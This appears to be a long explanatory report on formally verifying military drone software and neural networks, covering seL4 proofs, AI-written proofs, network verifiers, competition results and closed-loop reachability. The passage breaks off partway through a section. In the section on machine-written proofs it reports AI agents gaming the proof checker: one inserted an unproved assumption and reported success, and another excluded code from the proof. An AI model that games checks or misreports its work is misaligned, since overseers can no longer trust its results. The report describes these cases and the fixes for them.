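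DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. That is fair for the kernel's own behaviour but too strong for the aircraft as a whole, as a list of the theorems shows. The following table combines the accounts in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Fisher et al. and Cofer et al.

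| Part | What the teams proved | What they did not prove |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The C code behaves as its specification predicts, and partitions cannot alter or read each other's data without permission | Absence of leaks through timing |
| Start-up of the partitions | A precise model of the start-up program produces the specified layout | The start-up program's actual code |
| Messages between partitions | Generated code for one kind of connection works as specified | The other kinds of connection |
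| Quadcopter architecture | The aircraft drops unauthenticated and malformed messages, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it | That valid messages reach it despite jamming |
| Code written in Ivory | No memory errors | In general, that the code computes the right result |
| Little Bird's flight computer | The monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a set area is correct | The commercial operating system underneath |

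No single theorem covers a complete aircraft. AGREE's proofs start from the contracts of the smallest components, and engineers have to support those contracts by other means, such as ordinary testing. The seL4 team describes the link between its theorems and the security analysis of the whole system as informal, though it considers a complete theorem feasible. DARPA reports that about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code were rewritten "with formal methods", but for much of that code the guarantee was memory safety, which would not prevent a gate from arming the missile for the wrong track.

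The requirements also rest on an assumption by Cofer and colleagues that "all commands sent by an authorized user are legitimate", including an order to crash the aircraft. They did not want to restrict in advance what a military user may do, and they see no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over an authorized user's identity. HACMS therefore protected the operator's commands against outsiders but did not restrict their content.

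Isolation also doesn't stop false data from arriving through a permitted channel. On Little Bird, a captured camera partition could at worst send wrong data to the mission software, which checked the data before using it. The same attack is more serious on the armed aircraft. An attacker inside the network's partition could send the operator a picture of a rocket launcher where there is a bus. If the operator then signed a command to attack, the signature would be genuine and every theorem about the gate would still hold.

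### From Little Bird to the Reaper

DARPA's later programmes aim to get these methods out of research groups and into ordinary defence companies. The current programme, PROVERS, is meant to let product engineers without special training build and maintain software with proofs. One result came in September 2025 from a team led by Collins Aerospace. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reported that the company's software for coordinating several drones ran unmodified in a partition on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission.

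The mission took place in a simulation connected to a real processor board. Two of the applications had to run outside seL4 because its support for multiple processor cores was unfinished. The demonstration makes it plausible that a manufacturer could isolate existing autonomy software without rewriting it, which matters for any aircraft that already has a neural network on board, but it did not show how the autonomy software behaves inside its partition.

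The kernel proofs now cover more processors. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the proof of confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design, after proving functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025. In June 2026 it also verified seL4's real-time configuration for RISC-V processors. Timing matters for the abort formula because integrity does not stop a neural network from using up the processor time that the gate needs to act on an abort.

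The seL4 kernel proofs leave two gaps. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* explains that a proof against timing leaks depends on a new contract between hardware and software. It also describes a long-standing gap between the kernel proofs and the programs that run on the kernel, which need a suitable formal description of its services. The gate is one of these programs. Engineers can prove the induction above and rely on seL4's integrity theorem, but combining the two into one machine-checked theorem takes additional work.

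In June 2025 the Air Force announced that it would apply formal methods over two years to the software of the MQ-9 Reaper, the first American armed aircraft in this line of work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* quotes Oren Edwards, the division's chief engineer, as saying the work extends "from the user interface to the flight control commands". The tools are to analyze older versions of the operational software, as a test of whether they find more flaws than conventional testing does. DARPA names the manufacturer, General Atomics, as the Air Force's partner.

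Unlike HACMS, the Reaper project analyses existing code. Fisher and colleagues had learned not to verify such code, because experts then have to work out what each part was supposed to do. Analysing the old Reaper software can turn up faults, but proving it correct would be much harder. The stated aim is resistance to hacking, and the announcement does not mention weapon release. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, which pays for part of the work, gives each project about 24 months, which puts the Reaper results around mid-2027. It will also assess the cost, time and expertise needed. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the responsible DARPA office, expected that a skilled and well-funded adversary could probably still break in, though with much more difficulty.

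A smaller Army test, of a light off-road vehicle called the MRZR, comes nearer to human command. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, write that a red team that had hacked the vehicle still could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. That is almost the human-command invariant. But their article doesn't formally state the property or list its assumptions, so this is a promising test result and not yet a theorem that others can examine. The three also warn that formal methods are no "silver bullet", and they treat the security of large neural networks as an open research problem.

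### Proofs written by machines

This level of assurance took eleven person-years for 10,000 lines of code, more work than most projects could manage. In 2026 AI systems made such proofs far less work to produce. Software checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption routines and internet protocols. Agents wrote nearly all of the 77,700 lines, and the checker confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. One encryption method took about six hours of human supervision, compared with six weeks of work for a junior developer. Philipp estimates an overall saving of 20 to 40 times but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on a single case. For most of the modules, the agents proved only that the program cannot crash or overrun its memory, which is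 a much weaker guarantee than functional correctness.

Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The AI system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. The effort of writing a proof is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a gate with three variables and five moves unproved.

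The proof still has to be about the right statement. In Philipp's project, an agent writing a secure-login protocol swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed because none concerned the order of the inputs. The error surfaced when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first packet failed. A weapon's authorization gate could contain the same kind of mistake. If an agent defined a valid token as "k is not 0", it could prove that the missile is armed only with a valid token, but a token for any vehicle on the road would count as valid. There is also no independent implementation to test the gate against unless the buyer pays a separate team to build one.

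Agents also found ways around the check. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, it inserted a command that tells the prover to assume a fact without proof, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp forbade the command, an agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Part of the remedy can be automated. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), a project in which many Claude agents verified a small operating system in parallel, uses a program that lists every axiom the main theorem depends on, though a person still has to read the list and the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' guide to one widely used proof checker, also recommends a set of tests before anyone relies on AI-written proof code.

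The checkers can have faults too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes errors that AI agents helped to uncover in the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision, so a false proof is much less likely to pass. The HACMS results should also be read differently now that AI agents are very good at finding flaws, because the red team's failures are evidence about human attackers of the 2010s. A theorem still holds against better attackers, but they are more likely to break whatever it does not cover.

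AI can also help write specifications. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), working within PROVERS, used language models to turn English requirements for an infant incubator into formal contracts. The first attempt ran for 33 minutes without completing any. With reusable rules extracted from a worked example, the system produced more than 40 contracts, and code that passed verification against them. Tahat and colleagues still call it "folly" to generate a lot of code that its developers do not understand, and they want contracts that people can inspect. For the gate, that means a person has to read m = 1 → k = s and decide whether it is what the commander meant.

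### What the theorem rests on

Even if the statement is right and the checker is sound, the proof about the gate holds only under assumptions about the rest of the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for that kernel. The proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct on ARM, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory work correctly. Cameras often transfer images this way, and if engineers leave that path unrestricted, a faulty camera driver could overwrite k without involving the kernel.

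Proofs can extend partway into the hardware. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a verified chain from application code down to the design of a processor, which AI agents produced in five weeks under Hickey's direction. But a proof about a design cannot show that the factory built the chip to that design, or that heat and vibration will not disrupt it in flight. The developers of seL4 give the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. A single flipped bit can change m from 0 to 1. Designers can make such an accident less likely by requiring two separate circuits to agree before the missile arms, but they need measured failure rates to estimate by how much.

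The gate also depends on cryptographic keys. With public-key signatures, the aircraft needs to store only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an enemy who captures the aircraft cannot use the stored key to sign orders. The public key still has to be protected from replacement, as the hijacked quadcopter showed, and seL4's integrity theorem helps with that. No theorem about the aircraft covers the private key in the ground station. An intruder who obtains that key can approve targets, and a gate that meets its specification will accept the approvals.

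A proof about source code does not cover errors made by the compiler, the program that translates the source into machine instructions. For seL4, an automatic tool checks the compiled kernel against the source on some processor types, but this does not cover the gate's own code. For that code, engineers could use CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. Fisher and colleagues note that a large testing campaign still found bugs in CompCert, all in places that the original proof had assumed to be correct. The alternative is to prove properties of the machine code directly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented such a proof for a complete Linux program, which requires trusting a model of the processor instead of the compiler.

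The assumption most specific to weapons is that no other path leads to the trigger. In the model, m can become 1 only through *Arm*. On the aircraft, current might also reach the firing circuit through the ground crew's test connector, the circuit that drops the missiles in an emergency, or damaged insulation. The architecture model includes these paths only if someone added them. Engineers have to rule them out with wiring diagrams, inspections and electrical tests on the finished aircraft, and repeat the work whenever a workshop changes the wiring, even if the gate's code stays the same.

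## Verifying neural networks

The gate cannot stop an operator from approving a target that the neural network has mislabelled, so it would help to prove properties of the network as well. This is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed formula that combines additions, multiplications and a few simple functions.

The most common of these functions is *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies ReLU to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same until somebody changes them.

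A *network verifier* takes in the network with all its weights, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the outputs. It looks for an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. In the file format of the field's yearly competition, the user describes what a counterexample would look like, and the verifier proves the condition by showing that nothing fits that description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The verifier returns "holds", "violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse.

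### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to derive a bound from the weights.

The method that requires the least computation is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and passes them on to the next layer. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so the method places their sum in [0, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method fails to prove the claim, but it hasn't found a violation either. An output of 2 is impossible because it would need x = 1 in the first neuron and x = −1 in the second, but the intervals do not record that both neurons receive the same x.

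Splitting on the sign of x restores that information. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron gives a value in [0, 1] and the second gives 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. If x ≤ 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives a value in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover all possible inputs, so the claim holds.

A neuron is *undecided* if its weighted sum is positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others. Once a case fixes every undecided neuron as on or off, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. For example, suppose a network has n inputs, each with its own pair of neurons, and outputs the sum of all the pairs. To prove with intervals that the sum never exceeds n, the verifier has to fix the sign of every input, which takes 2ⁿ cases, or more than a billion for 30 inputs. In general, k undecided neurons have up to 2ᵏ on-off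 patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Many of those patterns never occur. In the small example, x and −x cannot both be positive, so one of the four patterns is impossible. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) use a bound on how many can occur in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most on the order of n^(h·d) linear pieces. With five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, this comes to roughly 10⁵¹, which is far fewer than 10⁹⁰ but still too many to list one by one. The bound is no help for a camera image, which has thousands of inputs.

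The size of the region matters too. In a smaller region each neuron's sum varies less, so fewer neurons are undecided. This is the main reason proofs about image networks usually concern very small changes to a picture.

### Solvers and bounds

*Reluplex*, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made exact verification practical for small networks. It extends the simplex method, the standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU that connects them. To look for a violation in the example, it might start with x = 1 and neuron outputs of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. The second neuron's input is −1, so its output should be 0. Correcting that output makes the total too small, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output, which then no longer matches its input. If repairs to a neuron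 keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It can often rule out a violation after splitting on only a few neurons.

*Marabou* followed in 2019. It reasoned better about bounds and could work on several parts of a problem in parallel. A newer solver, NeuralSAT, also records combinations of on and off neurons that it finds to be impossible, so that it can avoid them elsewhere in the search.

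*CROWN* (2018) instead encloses each neuron between two straight lines. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the claim without splitting, because x cancels out. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve information about how each neuron depends on the input. CROWN propagates such lines through all the layers, using far less computation than an exact solver.

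Lines are not always enough. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) never exceeds 0 on the same region. The upper line for the first neuron is again (x + 1)/2, and the lower line for the second can be any 2ax with a between 0 and 1. This gives an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 − 2ax on the output. The maximum of this bound is smallest at a = 1/4, where the bound is 0.5 for every x, so the lines cannot prove that the output stays at or below 0. Splitting the region at x = 0 does prove it, because the output is 0 when x ≤ 0 and −x when x ≥ 0.

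*Branch and bound* combines the two ideas. The verifier computes linear bounds for the whole region, and if they are too loose, it splits one neuron or one input range and computes tighter bounds for each half. It discards every half it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, works this way on graphics processors. The α stands for tuning the slopes, as with a above, and the β for building the splits into the bounds. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, branch and bound settles any question about a ReLU network, whereas linear bounds alone may stop at "unknown".

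### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Katz's group popularized a test problem from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The problem consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, a strong right turn, and doing nothing. The system chooses the action with the lowest score. One of the ten properties requires, roughly, that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

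Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 cases to check. In the original work, some took seconds and others took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools resolved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so a reasonable-looking requirement can be false even for a network this small. Each proof also covers only one advisory at a time, and showing that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart requires analyzing the whole control loop.

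The competition now covers far more than ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. A year later, the competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these (94%), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

That share makes verification look easier than it is, because almost a third of the questions come from safeNLP, a benchmark on sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. Without safeNLP, the share is 91%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

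| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
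| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet the tool proved all 18 properties, some of which involve changes to only a few pixels. The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for vehicle recognition. Two of the three traffic-sign networks label more than 95% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any label stable, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 36 of 45 cases.

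### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. The organizers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result, which cancels out 15 correct answers. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in 2026. Agate had the most, 955, because of a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals include both false answers of "holds" and answers of "violated" without a valid counterexample. For a weapon, a false "holds" is much worse than an unsupported "violated", since nobody would keep looking for the fault.

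False "holds" verdicts are also harder to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" verdict usually comes without a certificate, so the organizers can refute it only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the designers had removed most questions with easy counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, ACT incurred penalties on seven of the eight questions where the property was false, so its perfect score on the transformer benchmark is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

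Two benchmarks directly test whether verifiers give correct answers. SAT ReLU contains 100 questions with answers known in advance, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions and had no incorrect results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the program. Its record is encouraging, but it comes from testing and doesn't prove that the verifier is correct. A small independent checker examines every step of the AI-written software proofs described in the previous section. Most network verifiers lack such a checker, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

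### How hard the problem is in theory

Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Verification is the opposite problem, deciding whether *no* counterexample exists, and is coNP-complete.

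The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons. Its second output is the sum of ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over every variable a. For a between 0 and 1, this term is zero at the two ends and positive in between, so the second output is zero only when every variable is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input in this range makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

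This network has one hidden layer but two outputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. No one yet knows whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, which is the P versus NP question.

Until October 2026, researchers often relied on a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c above 0. Froese and colleagues used it to argue that listing all the linear pieces of a network, which takes about n^(h·d) steps, is essentially the best possible method. The argument no longer holds, because OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the hypothesis by finding a 3-SAT algorithm faster than it allows.

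Other results by Froese and colleagues don't depend on it. They also proved that verification is hard under a weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. If that assumption holds, no algorithm can guarantee a running time that is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several other lost bounds from the same assumption. It also discusses a proposed replacement hypothesis about finding cliques, which are groups of mutually connected points in a graph. Because Froese and colleagues start from a clique problem, that hypothesis would probably restore their lost bound as well. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues for returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't refute.

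None of this makes a verifier faster today. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that an improved version of that algorithm would overtake the best older methods on general 3-SAT at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with more than two billion digits. NP-completeness also has limited practical meaning, because it concerns the worst case. Four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU questions, which encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

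### A stable label can be wrong

What do people actually prove about image networks? Most often it is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular picture do not change its label. Let p be the picture, c the label that the network gives it, and f_j(x) the network's score for label j on picture x. The property is

for every x with |x_i − p_i| ≤ ε for all i, and every label j ≠ c: f_c(x) > f_j(x)

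Here i indexes every colour value of every pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed to each value. For the transformers in the table, ε is 1/255, a single brightness step. The statement is strong in one respect, because it covers every combination of such changes, including any that an attacker might find by search.

Proving this formula shows that the network keeps the label c under small changes to the input p, but not that c correctly describes the vehicle. The label is the one the network assigns to p or, at best, one that a person assigned. If the network mistakes a lorry full of pipes for a rocket launcher, a verifier can prove that it will make the same mistake under every small change in brightness. Proving the label correct would require an exact definition of a rocket launcher in pixels, which nobody has and which would make the network unnecessary.

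The property also covers only small changes to one picture, far smaller than those that occur on a road. The MetaRoom benchmark uses camera movement instead of brightness steps. Its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 labels stable under such movements, but a camera on an aircraft moves much further between two frames.

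Larger neighbourhoods are possible, but with lower accuracy. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically so that verifiers could prove properties of them. The standard-width network for changes of up to 2/255 labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the verifier proves the correct label stable for 66.0% of the test set. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5%. Commanders would have to choose between a network that is right more often and one with more provable labels, and neither is attractive for a weapon at these accuracies.

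The benchmark closest to the example aircraft uses a simplified version of YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around objects. The property requires that at least one box still shows the right object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the picture. α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 cases. The pictures are only 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. More importantly, the property only requires that a real object does not disappear. A network could satisfy it and still draw an additional box around a bus and call it a rocket launcher, which is the more dangerous error here.

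ACAS Xu did not have this problem because its inputs were already distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer could write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers. With a camera, the network itself has to turn the scene into those numbers.

One attempt to close the gap puts a second network in front of the first. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the drawing. The verifier treats both as one network and checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The input is then a meaningful quantity, as in ACAS Xu. Of 21 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12. This improves on brightness steps, but the proof covers only scenes the generator can draw. The generator learned from examples what a vehicle looks like, and no proof shows that it learned correctly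 or that it can draw a launcher under camouflage netting.

A more modest approach is to state properties that any sensible vision system should have. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) thought it difficult to define correct vision in general, but they expected progress from asking what the surrounding control system needs. Their examples include *object permanence*, the rule that things do not vanish or turn into other things from one frame to the next. The tracker broke this rule when the fuel lorry came out from under the bridge as track 7. Almost all the competition's questions about image networks concern a single picture, whereas checking object permanence requires a sequence.

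### Rounding and retraining

The mathematics behind most verifiers uses exact real numbers, but a processor rounds after almost every step. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because there is no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, so two chips with the same weights and picture can compute slightly different scores. If two labels are nearly tied, the chips can choose different ones.

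Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the required conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the organizers have run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the fixed environment also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case still depends on one implementation.

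Verifiers also run on ordinary processors, so their own bounds contain rounding errors. A tool can keep its bounds sound by always rounding in the safe direction. The French tool PyRAT does this, but only on a CPU, not on the faster graphics processors.

The simplest precaution for the aircraft is to leave a margin for rounding error. In the two-neuron example, the bound of 1 is so far below 1.5 that no realistic rounding error could push the output past the limit. For an image network, engineers could require the correct label's score to exceed every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error, which they would have to calculate for the actual chip. If the manufacturer compresses the weights to 8-bit numbers to save power, as is common on small devices, the compressed network is a different function and needs its own proof.

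Retraining a network also means that its proof no longer applies, because a proof covers one set of weights and training changes nearly all of them. If retraining changed the small network to 1.6·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), its output at x = 1 would be 1.6, above the limit. An armed force that retrained its network every month to recognize a new type of vehicle would have to repeat every proof each time.

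Repeating these proofs after retraining mostly takes computer time. Because the verifier works automatically, a retrained network doesn't need the years of expert work that went into the first seL4 proof. But the verifier may fail on the retrained network even if it behaves as well as the original. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided neurons. On a mix of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN answered all 120 questions, but PyRAT answered only 94.

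Comparing the new network with the old one may also help. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that involve several networks. An engineer could ask whether the retrained network's scores stay within a certain distance of the old scores for all inputs in a region. If they do, old proofs with a large enough margin would still hold for the new network in that region. But retraining is supposed to change the network's behaviour somewhere, and the comparison should fail there.

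### Transformers and robot foundation models

Many newer vision systems use *transformers*, the type of network behind chatbots. Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then turns scores into proportions with an exponential function. Fixing neurons as on or off makes a ReLU network linear but not a transformer, so verifiers have to enclose these curved functions between lines and repeatedly split the input ranges to make the lines fit.

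The transformers in the competition are accordingly small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they label about 60% of test pictures correctly. Their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of the 200 questions within the limit of 100 seconds each. The designers had already removed the questions that simple linear bounds could settle, so the typical case is easier than this result suggests.

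*Robot foundation models* take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They often have billions of parameters, and one with seven billion would be about 90,000 times as large as the biggest transformer in the benchmark. The VGG16 result shows that a verifier can sometimes handle a very large network if the input region is small enough. But a proof that covered only a small region around one image and one instruction would be of little use for a foundation model, because people want such a model for its ability to handle new scenes and instructions. The specification would also have to define when a movement fulfils an instruction like "watch the road and report launchers", which is no easier than defining a launcher in pixels.

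Some tools offer a weaker guarantee for networks too large to verify by proof. NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, can run a large network on random samples from a region of inputs and calculate bounds that will contain the output with a stated probability. This method scales much better than proof. However, the probability applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples, so it does not cover an enemy who deliberately paints a vehicle to confuse the network.

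## Verifying a whole vehicle that contains a neural network

A network verifier takes a range of inputs as given. On a moving vehicle, the network's output affects its next input, because it changes where the vehicle goes and therefore what the camera records. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. A small error on one picture can take the vehicle to a place where the network makes a larger error on the next, and a proof about single pictures does not cover this.

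Suppose jamming has made satellite navigation useless, so the aircraft follows the road by camera. Every second, a network estimates how many metres the aircraft is to the right of the road, and the autopilot flies half that distance back to the left. Let x be the true offset and e the network's error. The estimate is x + e, so a second later the offset is

x⁺ = x − (x + e)/2 = x/2 − e/2

Orders confine the aircraft to a corridor extending 300 metres on each side of the road. Whether it stays there depends on the autopilot as well as the network. If the autopilot corrected by 2.5 times the estimated offset, each offset would be −1.5 times the previous one even with a perfect network, and the aircraft would swing out of the corridor.

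### Sets of states, step by step

*Reachability analysis* works out where a loop can go from all its starting states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes each step as taking a set of states and calculating another set that is guaranteed to contain every possible successor. The calculated set is usually larger than the exact one, which is intractable to compute for a neural network combined with nonlinear physics. If no set contains a forbidden state, the vehicle is safe for the number of steps calculated. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the approximation may have added that state.

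Suppose the aircraft starts within 100 metres of the road and the network's error never exceeds 20 metres. The simplest method first bounds the correction at (100 + 20)/2 = 60 metres either way, then adds this to the maximum offset of 100 metres to get a bound of 160 metres. The formula for x⁺ gives a bound of only 100/2 + 20/2 = 60 metres.

| Seconds | True limit on the offset | Limit from the simplest method |
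|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 m | 100 m |
| 1 | 60 m | 160 m |
| 2 | 40 m | 250 m |
| 3 | 30 m | 385 m |

After three seconds, the simplest method can no longer prove that the aircraft is still in the corridor, although the aircraft is within 30 metres of the road. The method does not track the fact that the correction always opposes the offset, much as interval arithmetic did not track the link between the two neurons in the earlier example. Each step then starts from a set that is already too large.

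*Closing the Loop* (2026) calls this method *concrete* reachability and uses it as a loose first pass. Its tighter *symbolic* method preserves such links by carrying formulas in the starting state from one step to the next. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also describes bounding several steps in a single calculation. The tighter methods need more computation. For exact sets, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that complexity grows with the number of undecided neurons, which depends on the starting set, the network and the number of steps. Splitting the starting set into cells also helps, but dividing each of six variables into ten slices produces a million cells.

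A real aircraft also keeps moving between decisions, so it could leave the corridor and return before the next check. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles this by alternating two calculations. The first bounds the network's command, and the second holds that command constant and computes a region that contains the whole path until the next command.

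Sometimes proving a property over a single step is enough to prove it for the whole flight. Suppose an aircraft that is within 100 metres of the road is always within 60 metres a second later. It is then still within 100 metres, so by induction it stays within 100 metres for as long as it flies.

All of this depends on the 20-metre figure, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that anyone can prove such a figure for a camera. Some researchers replace the camera with a trained network that generates the images, like the generator in the cGAN benchmark, and analyse the whole loop with it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does this with one fixed image for each state of the vehicle, in four simulated tasks, including a braking car. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lets the generated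 images vary at random and first samples many runs to find easy failures. Like the cGAN results, these proofs apply to generated images and not to images from a real camera.

### Contracts between the camera and the rest

Another approach leaves the camera out and writes down what the rest of the vehicle needs from it. The HACMS teams used contracts like this between ordinary programs. For two parts M₁ and M₂, an assumption A and a property P, the basic rule is:

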